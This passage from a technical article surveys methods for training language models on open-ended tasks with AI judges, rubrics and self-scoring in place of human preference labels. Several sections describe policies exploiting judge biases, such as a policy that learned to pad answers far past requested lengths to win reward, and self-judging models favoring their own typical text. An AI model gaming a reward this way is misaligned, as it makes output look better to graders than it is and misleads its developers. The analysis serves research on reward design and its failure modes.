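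Gorbett and Shirazi address such tasks with *cross-model entropy*, which takes the reward from a second language model, the *verifier*, usually of a different family from the policy. The reward for each token is the logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives it:

$$r_{i,t}=\log\pi_{\text{ver}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

If the verifier gives a token a probability of 0.5, the reward is about −0.7; at 0.05, it is about −3.0. The policy therefore learns to write text to which the verifier assigns high probability. Unlike the AI judges that DeepSeek used for helpfulness, the verifier is not instructed to judge the response.

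GRPO then compares the rewards at each position across the group. The thirtieth token of one response is compared with the thirtieth token of each of the others, even though they may belong to completely different sentences. Gorbett and Shirazi describe this token-by-token version as a heuristic. For a simpler version that gives the whole response one reward, they show that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ver}}(y\mid x)\big]=-H(\pi)-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ver}})$$

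Raising this reward makes the policy more like the verifier and its responses less varied. The procedure is closely related to *distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate another. The verifier in the main experiments was a Gemma model that Google had already trained to follow instructions. If Google used human preference labels for that training, the policy benefits from them indirectly.

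Gorbett and Shirazi trained models of 0.5 to about 1 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and discarded its annotations. Those annotations came mainly from AI feedback, as the dataset's subtitle indicates (*Boosting Language Models with Scaled AI Feedback*), so discarding them saved few if any human labels. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compared responses to 805 other prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won, counting a tie as half a win.

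| Starting model | Against the starting model | Against the developer's further-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.0 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 61.2 | 9.2 |
| OLMo-1B-SFT | 61.4 | 44.0 |

All four models improved, but none matched the version its developer had trained further. For the first three, that version had usually also learned from example responses, so the gap doesn't show the value of preference labels alone. OLMo provides a closer comparison because its further-trained version started from the same model and used Direct Preference Optimization. Gorbett and Shirazi say their method "matches" that version. The two scored almost equally against a third model, winning 36.2% and 37.6% of comparisons, but cross-model entropy won only 44.0% of direct comparisons.

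Unlike many label-free experiments, this one included a control for spurious gains. A verifier with random weights still raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's win rate against its starting model to 55.8%. The best verifiers raised it to 70.0%, so almost 30% of their gain over 50% might not have depended on any meaningful judgment of the text. The weakest trained verifier raised it to about 59%, only slightly more than the random one. More capable verifiers generally produced better policies, which suggests that the rest of the gain came from what the verifiers had learned.

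Cross-model entropy also did better than RENT's entropy reward on the three models tested with both. The difference was large for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had a 58.0% win rate against its starting model when trained with RENT. Two models that were already instruction-tuned won only slightly more than half of the comparisons with their original versions under either method.

Predictable text can still be false. When asked for the capital of Australia, the original Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct correctly answered only "Canberra". After training with cross-model entropy, the model also falsely claimed that Canberra was the country's largest city and lay on the northern coast. A small verifier may assign such sentences high probability because they resemble many true descriptions of capital cities.

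A penalty for moving away from the reference model could limit how closely the policy comes to imitate the verifier. Gorbett and Shirazi mention this safeguard, but their listed settings give it a weight of zero. They did not test long training runs or have people rate the responses, so the experiments don't show how many human preference labels the method could replace.

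## Can another model or a written rubric replace human raters?

Another language model can do much of the labeling for open-ended tasks. In a 2023 comparison, people liked policies trained on AI labels about as much as policies trained on human labels. But developers usually rely on some human judgments to choose, train or check the AI judge, and a policy can exploit the judge's biases. Using AI labels doesn't require a group baseline, since researchers were training models on them before GRPO existed.

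### AI labels before GRPO

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harmful responses without any human labels for harm. A short list of written principles, the "constitution", took the place of those labels. Training had four steps:

1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful responses. When a user wanted to hack into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it recommended an app.
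2. The assistant criticized its own answer in light of a principle and rewrote it, this time advising against hacking as an invasion of privacy. A pretrained model then learned to imitate many such rewritten answers.
3. The resulting model wrote two responses to each prompt in a set of harmful prompts, and a language model chose the better one according to a principle.
4. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices together with human labels for helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

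About ten principles replaced what would typically have been tens of thousands of human labels, but only for harmlessness. People still supplied the helpfulness labels, and the assistant in step 1 had already learned from such labels.

Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm, but the comparison was not entirely even. The crowdworkers who made the earlier labels had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, while those who judged the final models were told to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Fresh human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed some of the gap. The principles still had a practical advantage, because Anthropic could change the goal by editing a sentence instead of collecting a new dataset.

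Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI labels directly. They had Google's PaLM 2 Large label datasets of response pairs that people had already labeled. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of a much smaller PaLM 2 model. People judged the resulting models' responses, and the table gives their judgments in percent.

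| Measure | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the model before reinforcement learning | 71 | 73 |
| Helpful dialogues: wins against the model before reinforcement learning | 63 | 64 |
| Harmless dialogues: responses that people rated harmless | 88 | 76 |

In direct comparisons with policies trained on human labels, the policies trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogues, neither of which is statistically distinguishable from a tie. Lee and colleagues estimate that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. On a fourth dataset, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after they corrected for response length.

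Human labels still helped to set up the AI labeler. For each task, Lee and colleagues tried several prompts and used the one that produced judgments closest to people's on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labeled examples. A developer without human labels could not have chosen a prompt this way. The labeler had been trained to follow instructions but had not gone through reinforcement learning, so earlier preference training probably influenced its judgments less than it would a typical chatbot's.

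In a variant of the experiment, a smaller PaLM 2 model scored the policy's responses directly during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. It rated each response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. For example, if it assigned probabilities of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the reward would be based on a weighted rating of 7.1. The resulting policy beat the starting model on 74% of summaries and 66% of helpful dialogues. This approach also avoids having a reward model that becomes outdated as the policy changes.

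Neither project used GRPO to get these results. *Constitutional AI* appeared more than a year before DeepSeek introduced GRPO, and Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE with a learned critic.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A conventional reward model outputs a number without explanation. In 2025, two groups trained judge models that write out criteria and an assessment before giving a score or verdict. Both groups used GRPO to train the judge instead of the policy.

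*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model. For each request, it writes a few principles that a good response should meet, assesses the candidate responses against them, and scores each from 1 to 10. During training, a judgment earns a reward of 1 if the highest score goes to the response that the dataset marks as best, and −1 otherwise.

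Suppose the judge writes four assessments of responses A and B, and the first three score A higher. If the label favors A, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so GRPO gives the first three assessments an advantage of +0.58 and the last one −1.73. If the label favors B, all four advantages change sign. GRPO could not train the judge without the preference label, which plays the same role here as the reference answer in a mathematics problem.

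*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same rewards for a judge that chooses between two responses. If a request involves mathematics, programming or other reasoning, the judge solves the problem itself before comparing the responses. For other requests, it writes a weighted rubric. When asked to compare two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It then rejected an answer that listed symptoms not typical of the disease. A version trained without examples of good reasoning chose that answer, partly because the list was clear and well organized.

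RM-R1 learned to imitate example judgments written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Claude judged about 8,700 pairs of responses, and about a quarter of its judgments disagreed with the labels. For these, o3 received the label's verdict and wrote a new justification. This made the examples consistent with the labels, but if one of those labels was wrong, o3 would have argued for the wrong response.

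The judges did well on benchmarks that test whether a judge picks the better of several responses. The 32-billion-parameter model behind one version of RM-R1 scored 85.8% on RewardBench before this training and 91.4% after it, so the off-the-shelf model already matched most of the benchmark's labels. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 across four tests with one judgment per example. Adding up 32 judgments raised the average to 71.0, and having another model discard the weaker judgments first raised it to 72.8. GPT-4o averaged 71.3.

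Liu and colleagues also trained a conventional reward model on compatible data. It averaged 68.6 across the four tests, lower than DeepSeek-GRM, but it beat the best version of DeepSeek-GRM by 68.3 to 67.2 on the only test that was specifically about preferences.

Neither set of results shows how well a policy would perform if trained on these judges' scores. Liu and colleagues leave that to future work and note that writing out each assessment makes the judge much slower than a conventional reward model. This is a serious obstacle when a policy produces millions of responses. DeepSeek-GRM can score a whole group of responses at once, but RM-R1 only compares pairs, so comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 judgments.

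### Who labeled the judges' training data

RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM were both trained on a collection of about 82,000 response pairs, which *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) assembled from public sources. The table below shows who or what labeled each part of the collection and how many pairs from each source were used to train RM-R1.

| Source | Pairs in the Skywork collection | Pairs used for RM-R1 | Who or what decided which response was better |
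|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 7,221 | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 6,709 | People |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| Magpie | 59,539 | 31,712 | ArmoRM, another reward model |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | – | 8,000 | Known by construction, because a model inserted bugs into the code |
| Math-DPO-10K | – | 10,000 | Not stated |

People labeled about 17% of the Skywork collection and 19% of RM-R1's training pairs, roughly 14,000 pairs each, but even these labels are not strictly preferences. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response separately on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and the Skywork team then paired a response with one rated less helpful. WildGuardMix's labels record whether a prompt is harmful and whether a response refuses it. A simple rule then ranked refusals as better responses to harmful prompts and worse responses to harmless ones.

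The human share may be larger if indirect contributions count. For each Magpie prompt, ArmoRM scored five responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a pair. Any human ratings in ArmoRM's training data would therefore have influenced all 59,539 pairs.

The share of human labels in DeepSeek-GRM's training data cannot be calculated. Its 237,000 examples for reinforcement learning came from the Skywork collection, several other public datasets and DeepSeek's internal data, and Liu and colleagues do not say how many came from each. Some labels needed no rater because a program checked solutions to mathematics problems against known answers. DeepSeek also relabeled part of UltraFeedback, an AI-labeled dataset, because of quality problems.

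### From a written rubric to an advantage

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues proposed rubric rewards for tasks without a checkable answer in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). In outline, training with a rubric works as follows:

1. Someone writes the criteria and gives each one a weight. Developers may write one list for all prompts, as Anthropic did with its principles, or a language model may write a new list for each prompt.
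2. The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt.
3. A judge checks each response against each criterion.
4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the response meets, and the total is the reward.
5. GRPO turns the group's rewards into advantages.

A rubric for the earlier Reddit post about the first date could have four criteria: the summary mentions that this is a first date, mentions that the writer is nervous, mentions the trip to the beach, and is short. If the policy writes four summaries, they could receive the rewards and advantages in the table, which shows results under two sets of criterion weights. The content weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, in that order, and the brevity weights are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6.

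| Criteria met | Reward with content weights | Advantage | Reward with brevity weights | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First date, nervous, beach | 0.9 | 1.31 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| First date, beach, short | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.9 | 1.24 |
| Beach, short | 0.3 | −0.79 | 0.7 | 0.58 |
| Beach | 0.2 | −1.14 | 0.1 | −1.40 |

The policy learns to write more summaries like the first one under the content weights and fewer under the brevity weights, even though the judge's findings on each criterion are the same. Someone therefore has to choose the weights, and that choice reflects a preference. People supply a few numbers and sentences instead of thousands of labels, and each of these matters much more than a single label did. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their own principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and recommend that a larger group develop such principles in future.

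A language model can write the criteria, but they may not be good ones. Liu and colleagues tested this on difficult chat comparisons before building DeepSeek-GRM. GPT-4o chose the better response 76.1% of the time without criteria and 75.9% of the time with criteria it wrote itself. Its accuracy rose to 77.8% when they kept only the criteria that had led to correct verdicts. The smaller Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0% under the same three conditions.

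The filter needed labels to tell which verdicts were correct. It also seems to have used labels from the same comparisons the researchers then used to test the principles, so the gain on new comparisons could be smaller. In RM-R1, training on the labels without rubrics raised the judge's RewardBench score from 85.8% to 89.5%, and adding rubrics to its instructions raised the score only to 90.1%. On this evidence, a rubric can improve a judge slightly, but the judge still has to be checked against known preferences.

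### Labeling only part of the data

Developers can ask people to label only the data where human judgment is most useful. Constitutional AI had people judge helpfulness and a model judge harm. Simply mixing the two kinds of label may not help. Lee and colleagues found that a policy trained with both human and AI feedback did no better than one trained with human feedback alone, although they suspect that other ways of combining the two could work.

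RM-R1 provides an indirect estimate of how many labels reasoning can save. It compares a judge trained on about 9,000 labeled pairs with written reasoning to one trained on the full set of roughly 72,000 pairs without reasoning. The judge trained with reasoning scored slightly higher on average across three benchmarks (79.2 versus 77.4), using about 12% of the labels.

The saving came from the explanations that Claude and o3 wrote. A group baseline played no part, because this smaller judge had not yet gone through GRPO. The saving also depends on the benchmark. The judge with fewer labels was 1.9 points behind on RewardBench, and most of its overall lead came from RMB. The full RM-R1, which used all the labels, averaged 81.2. People had labeled less than a fifth of the pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about human labels in particular.

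*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a larger dataset that people and AI systems curated together. A reward model trained on it, based on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 92.8 on a test, compared with 64.7 for the previous version. *Skywork-Reward-V2* attributes its models' performance largely to data quality, but comparing the two versions does not separate the effect of human labels from the effect of more data.

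A more selective approach would send only the hard comparisons to people. For future work, Chen and colleagues suggest having people supply a preference when the judge's existing rubrics don't cover a new case. Asghari and colleagues' system, described earlier, selected comparisons by the reward model's uncertainty, though a larger model, rather than people, judged them.

### How a policy exploits a biased judge

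AI judges respond to features that have nothing to do with quality, such as the order of the responses, their length and their formatting. A group baseline removes some of these errors but not others. Suppose a judge's score is the response's true quality $q_i$ plus a small bonus $b$ for each of its $\ell_i$ words. After GRPO subtracts the group means $\bar q$ and $\bar\ell$, what remains is

$$r_i-\bar r=(q_i-\bar q)+b\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$$

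Subtracting the group's mean score removes any excess that every response receives equally, but it doesn't remove a preference for length, because the responses in a group differ in length. If four equally good responses have 200, 220, 240 and 260 words, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, however small $b$ is. The same was true of the brevity bonus described earlier.

*Position bias* is the easiest to counter. Lee and colleagues found it especially in smaller labelers, so they had the labeler judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the labeler gives response A a 0.9 probability of being preferred when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6.

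Biases in the data are harder to notice. Chen and colleagues found that in one part of the Skywork collection, with nearly 28,000 pairs, a chat-format marker appeared in every rejected response and in no preferred response. A judge trained on these pairs could have learned to choose by the marker alone. They left this part out of RM-R1's training data, so RM-R1 used fewer Magpie pairs.

The Skywork team had also found that, in the Magpie data, ArmoRM often scored responses from a model with 8 billion parameters higher than those from models with 70 billion. The team suspected a bias and subtracted 0.1 from the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.05 from those of one of the larger models. These adjustments reflected the team's own view of which models write better, and they affected which pairs entered the collection.

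Developers can also train a judge to ignore such features. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge trained in three stages. It first learned from example judgments how to apply rubrics. It then learned from pairs of good and bad judgments, in which the researchers changed the order, length or format of the answers without changing their meaning. Finally, the researchers used GRPO to reward it for giving consistent verdicts whether it scored answers separately or compared them.

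The 8-billion-parameter version agreed with human annotators on 76.8% of the examples in one test, compared with 69.6% for the model it started from and 72.8% for a general model with 72 billion parameters. Agreement fell only to 75.7% without the second stage, which targeted the biases, and to 74.5% without the consistency stage. Consistency and accuracy improved together here, although a judge can also be consistent by making the same mistake in both formats.

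These figures measure agreement on a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training can learn to exploit a bias in the grader that rarely affects scores in a test.

### A test with long answers

In *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Liang, Li and colleagues at the University of Maryland trained small Qwen models to answer open-ended questions and follow writing instructions. They state that "GRPO reduces the need for extensive human annotations" and present it as a remedy for PPO's dependence on preference data.

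Liang and colleagues needed no *additional* annotation because they reused earlier annotation, and they could have used the same reward with PPO. The reward came from PrefBERT, a model with only 150 million parameters that compares a response with a reference answer and predicts a rating from 1 to 5. PrefBERT learned from three existing datasets of rated answers, whose ratings Liang and colleagues describe as human. Each training prompt also needed a reference answer. Some of these came from Reddit users and other human writers, and some from an OpenAI model.

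Liang and colleagues compared PrefBERT with GRM-Llama-3B, a reward model trained on a version of the Skywork collection, and with ROUGE-L, a simple measure of how much a response's wording overlaps with the reference answer. GPT-4 and human annotators then rated the responses from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for the model with 3 billion parameters.

| Reward used in training | Average rating by GPT-4 | Average rating by people | Average length in words |
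|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.20 | 3.21 | 195 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 3.41 | 2.55 | 711 |
| PrefBERT | 3.31 | 3.36 | 258 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.11 | 3.31 | 183 |

The policy trained with GRM-Llama-3B learned to write very long answers. When a prompt asked for fewer than 100 words, the policy still wrote around 700, and some of its summaries were longer than the text they summarized. Many of its answers were cut off at the length limit. The Skywork collection includes the OffsetBias pairs, which are meant to teach reward models not to favor long answers, but these pairs make up only about a tenth of the collection and evidently did not prevent the problem.

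PrefBERT did better with people, perhaps because it compares each response with a reference answer, which makes padding less rewarding. But its lead over ROUGE-L was only 0.05 points, and the manuscript is an unfinished draft that gives no margin of error for the human ratings. The result for GRM-Llama-3B is much clearer, since GPT-4 rated its policy above the starting model while people rated it well below. If Liang and colleagues had used only an AI judge, they would have concluded that the reward model with the strongest length bias was the best.

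## Can a model score its own open-ended answers?

A model can score its own open-ended answers well enough to learn from them if other training first teaches it to judge. In the best-documented experiments, that training used preference data, some of it from people. Without preference data, the model judged answers only slightly better than it had before training.

In these experiments, the same model is both policy and judge. It writes an explicit score for each answer, so these methods, unlike majority voting, don't depend on answers matching.

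### Self-scoring before GRPO

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built such a system at Meta and New York University, shortly before DeepSeek introduced GRPO. They started from Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Each round of self-training had four steps:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote new requests in the style of existing ones.
2. The policy wrote four answers to each request.
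3. The same policy scored each answer out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preferred and a rejected response, and the policy learned from these pairs through Direct Preference Optimization.

If the model scores its four answers 4.3, 3.7, 3.3 and 2.0, it learns from only the first and the last. The method has no group baseline, so a model can train on its own scores without one.

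The model first learned to answer requests by imitating 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection in which people had also ranked the answers. In the same stage, it learned to judge answers using 1,630 example assessments. An earlier version of the model, trained only on the human-written answers, wrote these assessments, and the researchers kept only those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings.

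The table shows how the model changed. The second column shows how often the model's scores ranked two answers in the same order as people did. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

| Training | Agreement with human rankings (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Answer length (first measured version = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | 65.1 | – | – |
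| Example assessments added | 78.7 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| One round of self-scoring | 80.4 | 15.4 | 1.4 |
| Two rounds of self-scoring | 81.7 | 20.4 | 2.3 |

Training on the assessments filtered by human rankings raised the judge's agreement with people by 13.6 percentage points, while two rounds of self-scoring added only 3.0. The second round did not improve the model on a stricter measure, how often it put all the answers to a request in the right order. Yuan and colleagues expect the improvement to level off in practice, and they ran no further rounds.

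The policy's answers improved more than its judging did, but unevenly. Self-scoring did not improve the policy's win rate on mathematics and logical reasoning, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. The answers also more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the higher win rates, since judges tend to rate longer answers more highly.

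Later researchers still started with labeled data. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to write example assessments for a self-rewarding model and kept only those that scored the preferred response higher.

### Answering and scoring in one GRPO group

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, brought self-scoring into GRPO. Their method, Unified Reward & Policy Optimization, trains one model both to answer requests and to score answers. For an open-ended request, it works as follows:

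1. The model writes eight answers.
2. A program puts the request and all eight answers into a single prompt.
3. The same model reads this prompt and writes a list of eight scores.
4. GRPO uses the scores as rewards and updates the model on its answers.

If a model scored four of its own answers 8, 7, 5 and 4, their advantages would be 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The group baseline cancels any bonus that all the answers share, so the model can't raise its reward by giving all its answers higher scores. Like other judges, it can still overrate one kind of answer, such as long ones.

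The model learns to score from a different part of the training data, in which each request comes with several responses in a known order of preference. The model scores the responses, and its reward is *Kendall's τ*, which measures how well the order of its scores matches the known order:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{sign}\big[(s_i-s_j)(g_i-g_j)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses, $s_i$ is the model's score for response $i$, and $g_i$ is that response's position in the known order, with higher numbers for better responses. Suppose the known order from best to worst is A, B, C, and the model scores them 8, 5 and 6. It orders two pairs correctly (A over B and A over C) and one incorrectly, so τ is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. τ is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one.

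GRPO then compares several attempts at scoring the same responses. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0.33, 0.33 and −1, their advantages are about 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61, and the model learns to score more like the first attempt. As with the judge models described earlier, GRPO needs the preference data to identify the best attempt.

The data also includes mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a program can check. For the first 100 steps, the model trained only on these problems and the preference data. Lu and colleagues added open-ended requests afterwards, when the model had learned to judge answers more reliably.

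### What the 85.15 on RewardBench measures

Lu and colleagues report that one of their models scored 85.15 on RewardBench, compared with 83.55 for the separate reward model it replaced. Their results for different mixtures of training data show that a different model scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval. All the models started from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training data | Trained on its own scores? | RewardBench | AlpacaEval |
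|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | No | 57.22 | 41.61 |
| Preferences only (the separate reward model) | No | 83.55 | 42.24 for the policy it trained |
| Preferences and checkable problems | No | 85.15 | 31.43 |
| Preferences and open-ended requests | Yes | 84.70 | 43.11 |
| Checkable problems and open-ended requests | Yes | 62.39 | Not reported |
| All three in equal parts | Yes | Not reported | 44.84 |

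The model that scored 85.15 on RewardBench had never trained on scores it gave its own answers. It beat the separate reward model because it had also trained on mathematics and programming, so this result is not evidence that self-scoring produces a better judge. Most of its lead comes from difficult chat comparisons, one of RewardBench's four categories, where it scored 73.7 and the reward model scored 63.8. In the reasoning category, it scored two points lower than the reward model.

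When trained without preference data, the model scored 62.39 on RewardBench, only about five points more than before training. Lu and colleagues conclude that self-generated rewards are not enough to produce a reliable judge, at least from a base model, and that human preference data seems essential.

The experiment shows that this model needed preference data, but only some of it came from people. Lu and colleagues combined five public datasets and describe the known orders as "derived from human/AI preferences". People marked the preferences in HelpSteer3 and labeled about 17% of the pairs in the Skywork collection. UltraFeedback and OffsetBias rely mainly on AI labels, and Nectar was released with Starling-7B, a model trained on AI feedback.

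Training therefore still uses human preferences, although Lu and colleagues don't give the human share of the mixture. URPO didn't reduce the number of labels, because the separate reward model learned from the same five datasets. It saved the memory and the extra training run that a separate reward model needs.

Self-scoring helped the policy. Training on preferences and checkable problems alone lowered the AlpacaEval score to 31.43, and adding self-scored requests raised it to 44.84, which is 3.2 points above the starting model and 2.6 above the policy trained with a separate reward model. On AIME problems, the self-scoring model averaged 16.5%, compared with 12.1% for the policy trained with the separate reward model. With Qwen3-8B, however, the two methods' mathematics averages were almost equal (39.6 and 39.8). Training the standard Llama-3.1-8B failed, and Lu and colleagues switched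 to a version with extra training on reasoning.

### Comparing answers inside the group

A judge can also compare the answers in a group directly instead of scoring each one separately. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends this because similar answers often get nearly equal scores. The differences between those scores may be mostly noise, which GRPO magnifies when it divides by the group's small standard deviation, as it did with the brevity bonus described earlier.

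The most thorough alternative is a *round robin*, in which the judge compares every answer with every other. An answer's reward is its win rate:

$$r_i=\frac{\text{number of comparisons that answer } i \text{ wins}}{G-1}$$

Comparing four answers in pairs takes six comparisons. If the judge is consistent, the answers' win rates, from best to worst, are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as for the ranked summaries earlier.

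A judge may also have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, while preferring all three to D. A, B and C then each have a win rate of 2/3 and an advantage of 0.58, while D has a win rate of 0 and an advantage of −1.73. The policy learns to avoid answers like D and treats the other three alike, which is sensible when the judge's preferences don't rank them.

Using win rates as rewards is the closest that training comes to finding the better answers by comparing a group, though the judge makes the comparisons and GRPO only averages the results. A win rate also shows only how an answer ranks within its group, so the best of four bad answers still gets an advantage of 1.34.

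A round robin needs many comparisons in large groups (120 for 16 answers), so Zhang and colleagues tested tournaments that need fewer. In the one they chose, the judge first ranks the answers provisionally by comparing 15 of them with a reference answer, which the policy produces by always choosing its most likely next token. The answers then go into a knockout tournament in which the highest-ranked meet the lowest-ranked first, so that good answers don't eliminate each other early. Together, the two stages take 30 comparisons. In a test with groups of eight, training with this method raised the model's average win rate on travel-planning tasks from 16.4% to 32.5%, compared with 32.9% for a round robin.

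ArenaRL used a separate, much stronger model, Qwen3-Max, to judge the answers of a policy based on Qwen3-8B against a rubric. With tournaments in groups of 16 answers, the policy's win rate reached 41.8%, compared with 16.4% for ordinary GRPO, in which the same judge scored each answer separately. This comparison overstates the benefit of the tournament, because the judge received the policy's reasoning and tool use in the tournament but only the final answer in ordinary GRPO.

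Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, used even fewer comparisons to train a model for creative writing, mostly in Chinese. They picked one answer in each group at random as the reference. Answers that beat it got an advantage of +1 and the others got −1, without subtracting a mean. For example, if the second-best of four answers is the reference, the best gets +1 and the two weaker ones get −1. If each answer is compared with the other three in turn, its average advantage is 1, 1/3, −1/3 or −1, depending on its rank. These averages are the round-robin win rates on a different scale, so a random reference gives a noisy estimate of the round-robin result from fewer comparisons. Jia and colleagues discarded groups in which nearly all the answers won or nearly all lost.

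Their judge was again a separate model from the policy, although both started from Qwen3-32B-Base. The researchers trained the judge on about 10,000 pairs of texts with a marked preference, which they selected from an internal collection of 200,000 pairs. In describing the collection, they don't specify who marked the preferences.

### Self-judging in Kimi K2

Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, judged its own answers to open-ended requests. It compared them in pairs and ranked them, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). The report calls K2 a "critic" in this role, but K2 decides which answers are better, unlike a critic in PPO.

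K2's judgments depended on human input or checkable results in three ways. K2 first learned to judge from public and internal preference data. It then judged answers against written rubrics. Some expressed the values Moonshot wanted in an assistant, and others targeted reward hacking or came from human annotators for particular kinds of request. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot also kept updating K2 as a judge, using its attempts at tasks that a program could check.

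Like GRPO, K2's training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. The target change in the logarithm of the response's probability is proportional to this difference. If the reward is 0.5 above the mean and the constant of proportionality is 1, the target is to make the response $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as likely.

K2 shows that a developer was willing to use self-judging in a large commercial model. The report credits the method with better creative writing and understanding of users, but this is weaker evidence of how well self-judging works because the report does not compare the method with a separate judge.

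### Preference for the model's own writing

An AI judge may favor text that resembles its own, a bias researchers call *self-preference*. In a GRPO group, the model wrote all the answers, so subtracting the group's mean score removes any bonus they all receive, but not a preference for the answers most typical of the model.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes an extreme case, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Suppose answer A is four times as likely as answer B. If training fully succeeds, it adds the difference between their rewards to the difference between their log-probabilities, making A sixteen times as likely as B, whether or not A is better. The same sharpening eventually made confidence rewards fail in mathematics.

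A model that considers written criteria before scoring may behave differently. The judging tests described above can't show whether it does, because people wrote Open Assistant's answers and RewardBench doesn't use answers from the model being trained. A direct test would have both people and the model score the model's answers, then check whether the model overrates the ones it was most likely to write.

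### Errors that the writer and judge share

A model that has learned something false may include it in an answer and then mark it as correct when scoring the answer. Scoring the answer several times, as Yuan and colleagues did, would not correct this error.

Mathematics provides some evidence that a model can miss its own errors when it scores its answers, because a program can detect those errors. Yuan and colleagues found little improvement in mathematics, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly there. It proposes having the model judge individual steps of a solution. Missed errors may not fully explain these results, since Yuan and colleagues attribute their weak results in mathematics and reasoning partly to the Open Assistant requests, few of which involved reasoning.

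A stronger judge from another developer might catch some of these errors, though it would also make its own. Opinions and style often can't be checked against facts, so a preference shared by the model and the judge could go unnoticed until people read the answers.

### A judge that changes with the policy

When the same model writes and scores the answers, every update can also change how it scores. If it began to give longer answers slightly higher scores, training would make its answers longer, and nothing in the self-scoring step would correct this.

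Yuan and colleagues' results only partly support this concern. Their model's answers grew much longer, but its judgments agreed slightly more with human rankings after two rounds. They say more work is needed to find out whether reward hacking can happen in their system.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Lu and colleagues argue that a fixed judge limits the policy, because the policy eventually becomes more capable than the judge. They kept preference data in the training mixture, which should pull the judge back towards the labels, but removed the penalty for moving away from the reference model. For agents that use tools, *Reward Engine* (2026) instead freezes the reward while it is in use, after testing it on examples designed to expose its errors, repairing it, and checking that the repair hasn't broken earlier cases. Freezing prevents the judge from drifting, but a policy can still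 learn to exploit any error the tests missed.

### Who measured the improvement

AI judges produced most of the evidence that these methods improve open-ended answers.

| System | Main evaluator | Check by people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | GPT-4 | 50 requests, judged by the researchers without knowing which model had answered |
| URPO | GPT-4o | None reported |
| Writing-Zero | WritingBench, and a reward model trained on human annotations | 166 cases, for a related model only |
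| ArenaRL | Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4 | AI and human verdicts agreed in 73.9% of cases |

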